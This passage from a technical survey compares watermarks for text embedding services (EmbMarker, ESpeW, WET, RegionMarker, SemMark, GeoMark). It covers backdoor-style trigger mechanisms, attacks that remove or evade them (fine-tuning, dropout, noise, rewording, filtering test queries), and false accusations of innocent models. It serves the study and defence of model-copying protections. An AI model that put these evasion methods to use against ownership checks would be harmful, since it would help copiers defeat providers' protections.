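POSTER, the fingerprinting paper's method, solves for a rotation directly. Let p_i be the suspect's embedding of text i and q_i the provider's. The provider first subtracts the average from each set, which removes any translation. It then sums the products p_i q_iᵀ to form a matrix H, factors H by singular value decomposition into UΣVᵀ, and takes R = VUᵀ as the rotation. The original embeddings all have length 1, so the provider finds the scale by fitting a sphere to the suspect's embeddings and measuring its radius.

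After a mixed attack on the text clones, the mean squared distance between the two sets was about 25. Alignment reduced it to between 0.02 and 0.03, about the same as for an untransformed clone. POSTER treats this small remaining distance, rather than a watermark, as the evidence of copying and compares it with the distances to three other models.

At its threshold of 0.001, POSTER needed 2,000 texts to detect clones with 1,536-dimensional embeddings, and 500 were too few. For 128-dimensional face embeddings, it detected clones with 500 images but not with 200. Having fewer texts than dimensions leaves part of the rotation undetermined, which may explain the difference. A provider can still easily run a few thousand queries. A more serious limitation is that every suspect in these experiments was a clone, so the results don't show how often POSTER would wrongly flag a model that isn't one.

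*From Essence to Defense* fits a general matrix instead of a rotation. The copier uses principal component analysis to reduce the number of dimensions, and the provider estimates a matrix that maps the shortened vectors back to its watermarked embeddings, using texts it keeps out of the test. With this correction, EmbMarker, WARDEN and ESpeW all had p-values below 10⁻⁸. WET did badly, with p-values below 0.02 on MIND but above 0.57 on SST2, 0.08 on AG News and 0.98 on Enron Spam. The reduction permanently discards some directions, and inverting T magnifies the remaining errors.

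Fitting a general matrix can also make WET flag an innocent model, because the fit itself can introduce the watermark. Suppose the suspect is innocent and returns clean embeddings close to e_o. The matrix that best maps them to the provider's watermarked embeddings is T, apart from the rescaling to length 1. The provider would apply this matrix, then the inverse of T, and get e_o back, so the innocent model would match almost perfectly.

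The danger is smaller with trigger words, but it still exists. Any good embedding contains traces of the words in the text, and a matrix fitted to watermarked embeddings could map the traces of trigger words to the target. A provider can avoid this by fitting the matrix only on texts without trigger words. It should also run innocent models through the same procedure as a control, which the main results in *From Essence to Defense* don't include.

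Allowing only rotations in the fit is safer, but it also weakens a secret matrix T as evidence. Once the provider allows for a rotation by the copier, the rotation in T no longer counts as evidence, and only its stretching, TᵀT, still distinguishes it. The provider could test for this stretching without any alignment, by checking whether the cosines between the suspect's outputs match those between watermarked embeddings better than those between clean ones. This might work for WET, whose matrix stretches space unevenly, but VLPMarker's matrix is close to a pure rotation, so there is almost no stretching to detect.

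## Fine-tuning, dropout, noise and other changes to the clone

Applying a formula to the output doesn't change the clone's weights, so the watermark stays in the model. But copiers may also change the clone itself for ordinary reasons, such as training it further on legal or medical texts, choosing a smaller network to save computing costs, or storing its embeddings with fewer digits. If such changes erased the watermark, a copier could remove it without knowing it was there.

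### When further training overwrites a watermark

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data. Its effect on the watermark depends on which texts are in the new data and what embeddings the clone learns for them.

Take a very simple clone that adds up one vector v_w for each word in a text to get the embedding g(x). If the training target for the text is y(x), one training step changes the vector of every word in that text:

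v_w ← v_w − η (g(x) − y(x))

where η is a small step size. Words outside the text keep their vectors. Suppose "film" is a trigger word and the clone has learned to add a little of the target embedding whenever it occurs. Texts without "film" never change this, however long the training lasts. Texts with "film" do, but only if their y(x) has no watermark. In a real network words share weights, so training on any text slightly changes the response to every other word. The watermark can fade this way, but so can everything else the clone learned from the provider.

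A person can label pictures to make clean training targets for an image classifier, but can't write down the correct 1,536 numbers for a sentence. Training on embeddings from the provider's API would put the watermark back into the clone. A free embedding model would supply clean vectors, but training on them would turn the clone into a copy of that model. Wang and colleagues also rule out fine-tuning on class labels, because the embeddings would come to encode the labels and lose their general meaning. That leaves methods that train on texts alone.

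### The 2019 attack on image classifiers

Backdoor watermarks have a reputation for being easy to remove, and much of it comes from work on image classifiers. In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) attacked three kinds of watermark: small text printed on the image, a fixed noise pattern, and a set of 100 unrelated abstract images with prearranged labels. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), which both have ten classes, and split the training images equally between the owner and the attacker.

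In the black-box attack, the attacker sent 20,000 to 30,000 ordinary images to the watermarked classifier and trained a new network on the labels it returned. The white-box attack started from the owner's weights, shrank them with a penalty on large weights (regularisation) until the watermark was gone, then fine-tuned the network on labels from the watermarked model to restore its accuracy. Before the attack, the watermarked classifier almost always gave the prearranged label. The table shows how often the black-box copy still gave it and how long each step took.

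| Dataset and watermark | Prearranged label after black-box attack | Owner's training | Black-box attack | White-box attack, same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, printed text | 9.6% | 3.5 min | 3.6 min | 0.59 min |
| MNIST, noise pattern | 8.5% | 2.6 min | 4.1 min | 0.77 min |
| MNIST, abstract images | 8.6% | 2.6 min | 5 min | 2.1 min |
| CIFAR-10, printed text | 8.1% | 166 min | 244 min | 20 min |
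| CIFAR-10, noise pattern | 3.4% | 178 min | 208 min | 20 min |
| CIFAR-10, abstract images | 20% | 112 min | 158 min | 33 min |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so five of the six watermarks had disappeared. Full removal is doubtful in the sixth case, although Shafieinejad and colleagues count it as such. If an unwatermarked model matched each of the 100 abstract images with a probability of 10%, it would match 20 or more only about once in 500 trials. The black-box attack reduced accuracy by at most 0.3 points on MNIST and 3.7 on CIFAR-10.

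The white-box attack was also tested with information that a real attacker would lack. It is supposed to need no knowledge of the watermark, but the experiment used the trigger images to measure how much of the watermark remained and decide when to stop the shrinking step. Shafieinejad and colleagues suggest using a separate detector instead. They trained one on 294 marked and unmarked MNIST models, and it classified 33 others without error, but an attacker would first have to train hundreds of models with the same kind of watermark.

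The black-box result doesn't carry over to EmbMarker. Every embedding copier trains a new network on the victim's outputs, and EmbMarker's watermark survives this. The classifier's watermark disappeared because the attacker's images contained no triggers, so the labels held no trace of it. EmbMarker's triggers, however, are ordinary words that occur in the copier's own texts. The closest parallel among embeddings is RedAlarm, which uses a single rare trigger word and whose watermark also failed to reach the clone.

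The white-box attack is more relevant because copiers have full access to their own clones. But in its second step, restoring the clone's accuracy, the copier would need embeddings from the provider or the unaltered clone, and these carry the watermark for any text with a trigger word.

### Fine-tuning a clone with the ESpeW watermark

Wang and colleagues tested fine-tuning directly, on a clone trained with ESpeW embeddings of Enron Spam. They used SimCSE, a method that needs no labels or target embeddings. It runs each text through the network twice with different random dropout, which gives two slightly different embeddings h_i and h_i′. Training pulls these two together and pushes them away from the other texts in the batch by reducing

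loss_i = −log [exp(cos(h_i, h_i′)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(h_i, h_j′)/τ)]

where τ is a constant and the sum covers the whole batch, here 64 texts.

This loss can work against a watermark even if nobody has looked for one. A shared target makes the embeddings of texts that contain a trigger word more alike, and the loss penalises any similarity between different texts in a batch. In Fei and colleagues' sample of Enron Spam, 11% of the texts contained a trigger word, so a batch of 64 would include about seven of them.

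The table shows selected results. The last column converts each p-value into the largest gap between the two sets of test texts, assuming 20 texts in each.

| Passes through the data | Δcos | p-value | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.10% | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 19/20 |
| 1 | 18.45% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 18/20 |
| 5 | 7.91% | 0.0011 | 12/20 |
| 9 | 4.39% | 0.0040 | 11/20 |
| 20 | 6.80% | 0.00027 | 13/20 |
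| 35 | 5.82% | 0.03 | 9/20 |
| 50 | 2.21% | 0.08 | 8/20 |
| 100 | 3.60% | 0.34 | 6/20 |

At the usual p-value threshold of 0.005, the provider could still prove copying after 20 passes of fine-tuning but not after 35. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that the watermark survives all 100 passes. They argue that fine-tuning makes the embeddings unstable and inflates the p-value, so they judge this experiment by Δcos instead. Every Δcos in the table exceeds 1.09%, their strictest threshold.

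That threshold is unsuitable here because it comes from models without a watermark, and the paper doesn't say that these were fine-tuned. The jump from 8.10% to 18.45% after one pass suggests that fine-tuning changes the scale of Δcos, probably because pushing the embeddings of different texts apart weakens the direction they all share. Models without a watermark could then show larger gaps too, as they did after CSE. A change of scale can't raise the p-value, which rose because the two sets overlapped more.

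Fine-tuning therefore seems able to remove ESpeW, though the test used only 20 texts on each side. A larger test might still have detected the watermark after 35 passes, but after 100 the p-value shows no evidence of it.

Wang and colleagues also consider the attack computationally demanding, since copying usually takes fewer than ten passes. SimCSE runs every text twice, so 35 passes need roughly seven times the computing of a ten-pass copy. That is still manageable for a network the size of BERT, and it involves no API fees. A drop in accuracy would matter more, but the paper doesn't report the fine-tuned clone's accuracy. Nothing in the training loss ties the clone to the provider's embeddings, so after 35 passes on one small dataset it may have lost much of the quality that made the provider's model worth copying.

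### Dropout and the size of the clone

Peng and colleagues applied dropout to the small network on top of BERT while copying EmbMarker embeddings of SST2. Dropout randomly sets numbers to zero during training.

| Dropout rate | Δcos | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.07% | < 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.2 | 2.82% | < 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.4 | 0.87% | < 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

At a dropout rate of 0.4, Δcos fell by almost four fifths, or by about two thirds if the conflicting Δl2 figure is the correct one. The provider could still prove copying. Peng and colleagues report that copying no longer works well at rates above 0.4, but they give no accuracies. They conclude that dropout makes the clone learn both the provider's embeddings and the watermark less well.

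Wang and colleagues applied dropout to the embeddings while copying a model protected by ESpeW. The watermark failed only at extreme rates such as 0.7 or 0.8, which they say would leave the embeddings unusable. It survived lower rates even though ESpeW looks more exposed, because it changes only some of the coordinates (25% in this test). The watermark probably survives because training repeats. If each pass drops a fresh random half of the coordinates, the probability that a given coordinate stays hidden through all ten passes is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.8, it is 11%. Dropout also picks coordinates at random, so it hides watermarked coordinates as often as others.

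The EmbMarker watermark survived in clones built on all three sizes of BERT that Peng and colleagues tried, so even the smallest had enough capacity to learn it. The table gives Δcos, with the bound on the p-value in brackets.

| Dataset | Small (29 million parameters) | Standard (108 million) | Large (333 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 1.69% (< 3 × 10⁻⁴) | 4.07% (< 10⁻⁵) | 3.34% (< 10⁻⁷) |
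| MIND | 3.92% (< 10⁻⁶) | 4.64% (< 10⁻⁵) | 4.25% (< 10⁻⁶) |
| AG News | 10.65% (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 12.85% (< 10⁻⁹) | 11.43% (< 10⁻¹⁰) |
| Enron Spam | 2.35% (< 5 × 10⁻⁵) | 6.17% (< 10⁻⁶) | 2.93% (< 10⁻⁶) |

The standard version has the largest Δcos on every dataset, perhaps because the training settings suited it best. A larger network therefore doesn't always give a stronger signal. Size matters even less for the other watermarks. For WET, Shetty and colleagues found an AUC of 100% and a Δcos between 88% and 94% across all three versions. For ESpeW, Wang and colleagues report a Δcos of 64.5% with standard BERT and 65.3% with the large version, both with the lowest p-value that 20 texts allow. But all of these clones belong to the BERT family, and many current embedding models are more than ten times as large as the biggest of them.

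### Noise and rounding

A copier can also add noise to the embeddings. Shetty and colleagues tested WET against this by adding an independent, normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ to each coordinate, then rescaling the result to length 1. With 1,536 coordinates, the added vector has a length of about σ√1,536, or 39σ, so at σ = 0.05 the noise is already about twice as long as the embedding. The first row of the table comes from a separate run without noise.

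| σ | Length of the noise | Accuracy, Enron Spam | Accuracy, MIND | Δcos, Enron Spam | AUC, Enron Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 94.8% | 77.2% | 89.2% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 93.5% | 70.4% | 62.3% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 84.0% | 63.2% | 17.4% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 3.92 | 73.6% | 49.8% | 8.8% | 99.0% |
| 0.50 | 19.6 | 52.3% | 31.6% | 1.8% | 70.6% |
| 1.00 | 39.2 | 51.0% | 29.3% | 0.9% | 61.7% |

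Noise makes the embeddings useless long before it makes the watermark undetectable. At σ = 0.50 the spam classifier's accuracy is close to chance, but the AUC is still 70.6%. If the experiment used the paper's standard 250 texts in each set, the AUC without a watermark would be around 50%, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so even the 61.7% in the last row is strong evidence of a watermark.

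The fall in Δcos follows a simple rule. Random noise of length ℓ is nearly at right angles to the embedding, so it divides a cosine by √(1 + ℓ²). The Enron Spam results closely fit

Δcos = 89.2% / √(1 + (100σ)²)

which corresponds to noise of length 100σ instead of 39σ. The inverse of WET's secret matrix evidently magnifies the noise about 2.6 times. The fit also suggests that the noise was in the embeddings under test. In the training data it would have done less harm, because a clone trained on squared error averages out much of it.

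EmbMarker starts with a much smaller gap, so noise should hide it sooner. Noise at σ = 0.05 would shrink a Δcos of 4.07% against a stored target to about 1.8% and scatter each cosine by about 2.3 points. With 20 texts on each side the result would be borderline, but with 200 the difference would be clear. If the service added fresh noise to every answer, the provider could also send each text 25 times and average the embeddings, which would reduce the noise from 0.05 to 0.01.

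Rounding is a milder form of noise. Four-bit quantisation replaces each number with one of 16 levels and needs an eighth of the usual 32-bit storage, so a copier might use it just to save space. Wang and colleagues combined it with CSE against ESpeW, and the p-values stayed at 10⁻¹¹ or 10⁻¹⁰ on all four datasets, the same as with CSE alone. This is unsurprising because the rounding error is small. If the levels are evenly spaced and span four standard deviations on each side of the average, the typical error is about 0.004, less than half the weakest noise in the WET experiment. Wang and colleagues tested only rounded embeddings, not a clone with rounded weights.

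### Untested changes

Pruning deletes weights or whole neurons that contribute little to a network's output. It can remove a backdoor whose neurons are inactive on normal inputs. EmbMarker and ESpeW use ordinary words as triggers, so the neurons that respond to them are probably also active on ordinary texts, which would make them hard for a copier to single out. Peng and colleagues (EmbMarker), Wang and colleagues (ESpeW) and Chen and colleagues (GeoMark) didn't test pruning.

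Peng and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, quantisation or noise. Yang and colleagues' main comparison for RegionMarker covers CSE, rewording and changes to the embedding's dimensions, none of which changes the finished clone's weights. *From Essence to Defense* introduces two attacks, one to find watermarked samples and one to reduce the number of dimensions, and these also leave the weights unchanged. The evidence on fine-tuning an embedding clone therefore covers only one watermark, one dataset and one training method, with no innocent model fine-tuned for comparison.

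## Watermarks triggered by meaning instead of words: RegionMarker, SemMark and GeoMark

Watermarks triggered by specific words have several weaknesses. Rewording a text can delete the trigger words, SPA can detect the constant signal they add, and a test query made only of trigger words doesn't look like a customer's query. Three newer watermarks, RegionMarker, SemMark and GeoMark, instead use a region of the embedding space as the trigger. The provider watermarks a text if its embedding lies in a secret region, so watermarked texts have similar meanings but may have no words in common.

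A reworded text means nearly the same as the original, so it should usually stay in the same region. The provider can run the ownership test with ordinary sentences, and can also make the added signal depend on the text's meaning. But region triggers create a new problem, because texts in one region have similar embeddings in any good model, and that similarity can cause a false positive in an ownership test.

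### RegionMarker

Yang and colleagues presented RegionMarker at the AAAI conference in 2026. The provider first multiplies the original embedding e_o by a secret matrix P, which reduces it to four numbers:

v = P e_o

The matrix comes from principal component analysis (PCA). Four planes at right angles to one another, each defined by a vector n_i, then divide the four-dimensional space into regions. A text's region depends on which side of each plane it lies:

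bit i = 1 if n_i · v > 0, otherwise 0

Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) tends to give similar vectors the same code. Four-bit codes give 16 regions, and the provider picks 20% of them at random as triggers, which presumably means three.

Here is a two-dimensional example with n₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and n₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Suppose region 10 is the only trigger region.

| Text | v | n₁ · v | n₂ · v | Region | Watermark |
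|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was dull | (0.30, −0.10) | 0.18 | −0.26 | 10 | yes |
| The movie bored me | (0.26, −0.02) | 0.20 | −0.17 | 10 | yes |
| The film has its moments | (0.10, 0.05) | 0.11 | −0.02 | 10 | yes |
| The movie is good in parts | (0.08, 0.08) | 0.11 | 0.02 | 11 | no |
| Profits fell sharply | (−0.20, 0.15) | −0.07 | 0.24 | 01 | no |

Rewording the first sentence as the second changes nearly every word but keeps the watermark. The third sentence lies close to a plane, and rewording it as the fourth moves it to the other side.

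Each trigger region r has its own target w_r, the embedding of a chosen text. For a text in that region, the provider returns

e_p = Norm[(1 − λ) e_o + λ w_r], with λ = 0.2

If the original embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.70 to the target, the returned embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the target and 0.99 to the original.

The PCA step is used because embeddings crowd into a small part of the space. A random plane through the origin separates two vectors with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. Two unrelated texts with a cosine of 0.83 are only 34° apart, so one plane separates them 19% of the time, and four independent planes would leave them in the same region 43% of the time. If texts were spread evenly over the 16 regions that four planes create, two texts would share a region only 6% of the time. When Yang and colleagues skipped PCA, the SST2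 texts fell very unevenly across the regions, and CSE removed the watermark (p > 0.5).

To test ownership, the provider compares ordinary texts from each trigger region with texts from outside all the regions. Like WARDEN, RegionMarker keeps the largest Δcos and the smallest p-value. The table gives Δcos in per cent, with the bound on the p-value in brackets.

| Attack | SST2 | MIND | AG News | Enron Spam |
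|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.90 (< 10⁻⁴) | 15.67 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 19.71 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 11.91 (< 10⁻⁵) |
| CSE | 5.63 (< 0.05) | 14.15 (< 10⁻³) | 21.62 (< 10⁻⁴) | 26.27 (< 10⁻⁴) |
| Rewording, NLLB | 10.48 (< 10⁻³) | 9.34 (< 10⁻³) | 16.32 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 7.12 (< 10⁻⁴) |
| Rewording, DIPPER | 9.56 (< 10⁻⁵) | 5.98 (< 10⁻³) | 14.51 (< 10⁻⁷) | 4.80 (< 10⁻⁶) |
| Rewording, GPT-4o-mini | 7.35 (< 10⁻⁵) | 8.02 (< 10⁻³) | 7.52 (< 10⁻⁷) | 6.55 (< 10⁻⁵) |
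| Shift by 100 places | 2.77 (< 0.003) | 4.00 (< 10⁻⁴) | 4.76 (< 10⁻⁵) | 2.33 (< 0.01) |
| Cut to 1,024 numbers | 2.26 (< 0.004) | 2.67 (< 10⁻³) | 4.09 (< 10⁻⁵) | 1.96 (< 0.02) |

Yang and colleagues count all 28 results as detections because they use a threshold of 0.05. With three regions, that threshold allows a false-alarm rate of up to 15%. At 0.005, the published bounds no longer establish copying for CSE on SST2 or for the shift and the cut on Enron Spam.

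Without an attack, accuracy ranged from 77.2% on MIND to 94.7% on Enron Spam, about the same as without a watermark. The CSE attack lowered accuracy on SST2 from 93.2% to 87.9%, and the other attacks in the table lowered it by at most 1.1 points on any dataset.

The watermark survived rewording, but rewording with GPT-4o-mini still reduced Δcos by 38% to 62%. Many reworded texts evidently leave their original region. Yang and colleagues don't report how many, but *HaloMark* shows how easily such codes can change. With its differently built hash, 62% of embeddings changed code after a disturbance that left a cosine of 0.96 to the original. RegionMarker doesn't need every reworded text to stay in its region, because the clone learns the watermark as long as texts from a trigger region receive the target clearly more often than other texts do.

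The gaps in the first row are surprisingly large. Mixing in 20% of the target raises a cosine of 0.83 by only 6 points and one of 0.70 by 10. The 19.7-point gap on AG News would require a starting cosine of about 0.31, far lower than real text embeddings usually have. The mixing can explain the gaps of 2% to 5% that appear when the provider queries the suspect service for its targets again, as it does under a shift. The larger gaps may have arisen because the stored targets were unlike ordinary embeddings, or because texts inside and outside a region already differed before watermarking.

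Results for innocent models would help separate these explanations, but Yang and colleagues report none. Chen and colleagues rebuilt RegionMarker from its published description and ran its test on clones of an unwatermarked service.

| Dataset | Δcos, innocent clone | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.31% | > 0.17 |
| MIND | 2.11% | < 10⁻¹⁰ |
| AG News | 2.75% | < 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Enron Spam | 1.32% | < 0.006 |

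A provider using this test would have accused innocent models on at least two datasets, and on three at the 5% threshold. On SST2, some individual runs also gave p-values below 0.05. Chance can't produce p-values this small. If a region holds mostly sports news, its texts will be closer to some targets than other texts are, regardless of who trained the model. Taking the best of several regions makes this worse. Chen and colleagues probably compared many more than 20 texts with 20 others, because a gap of 2% would hardly separate such small groups completely. Larger samples make small natural differences easier to detect.

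These figures also weaken the evidence that RegionMarker survives changes to the output. With the output cut to 1,024 numbers, the copied clones had a Δcos only 0.6 points above the innocent ones on MIND and Enron Spam, and 1.3 points above on AG News. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different implementations. But without an innocent baseline of its own, RegionMarker's test can't show that such a gap comes from copying.

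Yang and colleagues tried more kinds of clone than most studies do. They copied the service with three sizes of BERT and two versions of Qwen2, a newer language model from Alibaba, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The p-value was below 10⁻⁴ for every clone on every dataset.

Besides the fine-tuning experiment on ESpeW, they ran a second in which they trained SST2 clones further on clean data from each of the other three datasets. Δcos was still between 3.79% and 8.93%, with p-values below 10⁻⁴. The new texts were news and emails, though, so this training may have changed the clone's response to film reviews only slightly. The experiment again had no innocent model for comparison.

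### SemMark

SemMark, the watermark in *From Essence to Defense*, also varies the added signal from text to text. Its regions work much like RegionMarker's. PCA reduces each embedding to six numbers, and six random planes divide the space into 64 regions. Half of the regions are triggers, a much larger share than in the other schemes.

For a text in a trigger region, a small neural network M turns the original embedding into a signal M(e_o). Two losses shape this network during training. The first makes similar texts receive similar signals:

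loss₁ = Σ |φ(cos(e_i, e_j)) − cos(M(e_i), M(e_j))|, with φ(x) = x + 1.5(x − x̄)

Here x̄ is the average cosine between embeddings, and φ exaggerates differences from it. If the average is 0.80, two texts with a cosine of 0.84 should receive signals with a cosine of 0.90, and two with 0.76 should receive signals with 0.70. The second loss keeps each signal at the same distance from its own text:

loss₂ = Σ |0.5 − cos(e_i, M(e_i))|

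The provider then mixes the signal in:

e_p = Norm[(1 − u) e_o + u M(e_o)]

The weight u ranges from 0.25 to 0.30, depending on the text's local outlier factor, which compares how densely other embeddings surround the text with how densely they surround its neighbours. More isolated texts get larger weights because changes to their embeddings are less conspicuous. At a weight of 0.30, an embedding's cosine similarity to its signal rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

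The ownership test uses 500 ordinary texts from the trigger regions and 500 from outside them. For each text, the provider compares the suspect's embedding with the signal that M produces for that text. This largely solves the problem with innocent models, because the second loss gives texts roughly the same cosine to their own signals, whatever their region. Innocent clones had a Δcos between −0.06% and 0.08% and p-values above 0.17.

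An experiment without M, in which all regions shared one target, confirms that a fixed target can lead to false accusations. Innocent clones had p-values below 0.01 on SST2, below 10⁻⁴ on AG News and below 10⁻¹⁰ on MIND and Enron Spam. Checking the sign of Δcos would have prevented a false accusation on SST2 and Enron Spam, where it was negative, but not on MIND or AG News.

The next table gives SemMark's Δcos in per cent and the p-value for each attack.

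| Attack | SST2 | MIND | AG News | Enron Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.67 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 15.51 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 7.49 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 5.95 (< 10⁻¹⁰) |
| CSE | 11.10 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 0.79 (< 10⁻⁶) | 15.97 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 16.90 (< 10⁻¹⁰) |
| PCA to 1,024 numbers | 5.56 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 16.83 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 10.31 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 9.01 (< 10⁻¹⁰) |
| Filtering test queries | 3.69 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 13.23 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 7.36 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 0.13 (< 10⁻¹⁰) |

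The clone learned a signal that changes with the text. Fei and colleagues had found it difficult to get clones to learn their own meaning-dependent watermark, so the design of the signal seems to matter. SemMark's first loss makes the signal change smoothly with meaning, which makes it easier to learn, and half the training texts carry the signal.

The p-values are low in large part because the test uses 1,000 texts. On MIND, CSE cut Δcos from 15.51% to 0.79%, yet p stayed below 10⁻⁶. With 500 texts a side, p falls that low once the largest gap between the two distributions reaches about 17%. With the usual 20 texts a side, a gap of this size would not be statistically significant, and the attack would have counted as a success. The watermark is still there, but comparisons with schemes tested on 20 texts unfairly favor SemMark.

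The last row of the table shows a new attack, Detect-Sampling, which the copier uses while the provider runs its test. The copier trains a BERT classifier to tell normal sentences from strings of random tokens, then returns random embeddings for any query the classifier flags as abnormal. This defeated EmbMarker, WARDEN and ESpeW on all four datasets, with p-values above 0.08, because the classifier flagged at least 98% of their test texts. It flagged only 1% of SemMark's test texts on SST2, 2% on AG News and 12% on MIND.

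The attack also hurts the copier's own customers. The precision figures imply that the classifier flagged about 27% of ordinary SST2 sentences and 68% of ordinary Enron subject lines, so customers who sent those texts would get random numbers too. The accuracy figures in *From Essence to Defense* don't reflect this, since they measure the provider's embeddings. A copier with longer texts would lose less, since the classifier flagged only about 1% of ordinary texts on AG News.

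On Enron Spam, the classifier also flagged 62% of SemMark's test texts. Δcos fell to 0.13%, and it was negative in tests with 100 to 300 texts in each set. The tiny p-value therefore isn't good evidence of copying, because the random answers may just have been unevenly split between the two sets.

A copier who reorders the embedding coordinates would defeat SemMark's basic test, as with WET. The table doesn't show this weakness, which arises because the signal M(e_o) isn't the embedding of any text, so the provider can't get it again from the suspect service. The provider could fit a matrix to undo the change, as *From Essence to Defense* does after PCA, but the fit can itself introduce the watermark. This may be why Δcos was higher after PCA than before on all four datasets.

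More surprisingly, *From Essence to Defense* doesn't test rewording, the attack that region triggers seem best suited to resist.

Utility is good by the usual measure, accuracy, which was between 77.3% on MIND and 94.5% on Enron Spam without an attack. Only the CSE attack on SST2 lowered it by more than two points, to 89.4%. The embeddings change more than in the other region schemes, with an average cosine to the originals between 0.945 on MIND and 0.968 on Enron Spam. *HaloMark* treats 0.95 as the minimum for finding near-duplicates, although 0.85 may be enough for general search. Raising the maximum weight from 0.25 to 0.45 on MIND increased Δcos from 10.86% to 30.40% but lowered the cosine to the originals from 0.97 to 0.82.

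### GeoMark

GeoMark, by Chen and colleagues, goes back to a single target but controls where the watermark applies. The provider picks one real text's embedding w as the target. It then chooses five anchors, each the embedding in its collection that is farthest from everything chosen so far:

a_k = the embedding e with the largest value of min(‖e − w‖, ‖e − a_1‖, …, ‖e − a_{k−1}‖)

Around each anchor, the provider draws a sphere just large enough to hold 4% of its collection. The spheres differ in size because some anchors have many close neighbours and others few. Together they cover up to 20% of the texts. If an embedding lies in at least one sphere, the provider returns

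e_p = Norm(e_o + 0.4 w)

After normalisation, this is the same as giving the target a weight of 0.29 in RegionMarker's formula. A text that falls in two spheres still gets the target only once.

Placing the anchors far from the target helps avoid falsely accusing innocent models. In a model without a watermark, texts near the anchors should lie no closer to the target than other texts, and often farther away. The provider queries the suspect service for the target text's embedding, then uses a one-sided KS test to compare how close ordinary texts from inside and outside the spheres lie to it.

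| Attack | SST2 | MIND | AG News | Enron Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent clone, none | 0.11 (> 0.38) | −2.66 (> 0.99) | −0.95 (> 0.99) | −1.97 (> 0.87) |
| None | 3.26 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 9.24 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 10.01 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 5.26 (< 10⁻¹⁰) |
| CSE | 11.25 (< 10⁻⁶) | 36.02 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 30.76 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 19.09 (< 10⁻¹⁰) |
| Rewording, NLLB | 1.32 (< 0.002) | 7.50 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 6.98 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 2.18 (< 10⁻⁵) |
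| Rewording, GPT-4o-mini | 1.77 (< 10⁻⁴) | 8.46 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 8.22 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 2.43 (< 10⁻⁶) |
| Shift by 100 places | 3.36 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 9.17 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 10.00 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 5.28 (< 10⁻¹⁰) |
| Cut to 1,024 numbers | 2.71 (< 10⁻⁷) | 7.41 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 8.25 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 4.04 (< 10⁻¹⁰) |

Every attacked clone passed the 0.005 threshold, and the weakest result came from rewording with NLLB on SST2. Without an attack, accuracy ranged from 77.2% on MIND to 94.7% on Enron Spam. CSE lowered it to 88.2% on SST2 and by 2.4 points on MIND, while the other attacks lowered it by at most 1.1 points. The cosine similarity to the original embeddings averaged about 0.98.

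The test is deliberately biased in the suspect's favour, which is why innocent clones have negative gaps. On MIND, the watermark has to raise Δcos by 2.66 points before it becomes positive. The bias helps only because the test is one-sided, as the usual two-sided version could also flag a large negative gap. When Chen and colleagues chose the anchors at random instead, some innocent runs on SST2 and AG News had p-values below 0.05.

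The shift left Δcos almost unchanged, because GeoMark's test always asks the suspect for the target.

GeoMark survives CSE even though it has the single shared target that makes EmbMarker vulnerable. Chen and colleagues argue that this is because the watermarked texts come from five distant neighbourhoods and don't form one group that the attack can isolate. When they enlarged each sphere's share of the Enron Spam collection from 0.5% to 2%, the watermark became detectable after CSE. The cosine between the target and its reconstruction from the removed directions fell from 0.979 to 0.958, so the part of the target that escapes removal grew in length from 0.20 to 0.29.

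That may not be the whole reason. RegionMarker also spreads its watermark over separate regions, but a version with one shared target failed against CSE on SST2, with a Δcos of 0.20% and a p-value above 0.08. GeoMark mixes in more of the target, and querying the suspect model for the target again magnifies whatever remains of the watermark after CSE. Chen and colleagues report that Δcos after CSE on Enron Spam rose from 21.94% with four anchors to 23.64% with eight. But the main experiment, with five anchors, gave 19.09%, so the trend may be noise.

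The spheres also depend on the provider's collection. Each holds 4% of those texts, but if a copier sends texts on other subjects, far fewer might fall inside, or none. RegionMarker and SemMark face a similar risk if a copier's texts avoid their trigger regions. A broad collection would probably reach some of these regions, but the experiments each used one narrow dataset, so they can't show how many.

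### Seven watermarks against the published attacks

For every scheme, the table below gives the number of datasets, out of the four, on which the published p-value establishes copying at the 0.005 threshold after the attack. The letters show which group ran the test: P for Peng, S for Shetty, W for Wang, F for Fei, Y for Yang and C for Chen, each with colleagues, and E for *From Essence to Defense*. An asterisk marks a test by the watermark's own designers, and a dash means none of these groups tested the combination.

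| Watermark | CSE | Rewording | SPA | Shift | Fewer dimensions | Filtering test queries | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbMarker | S 0, W 1, E 1 | S 1 | F 0 | P 4* | E 4 | E 0 | – |
| WARDEN | S survived*, W 0, F 0, Y 1, E 2, C 3 | S 1*, Y 1, C 3 | F 0 | Y 4, C 4 | Y 4, E 4, C 4 | E 0 | – |
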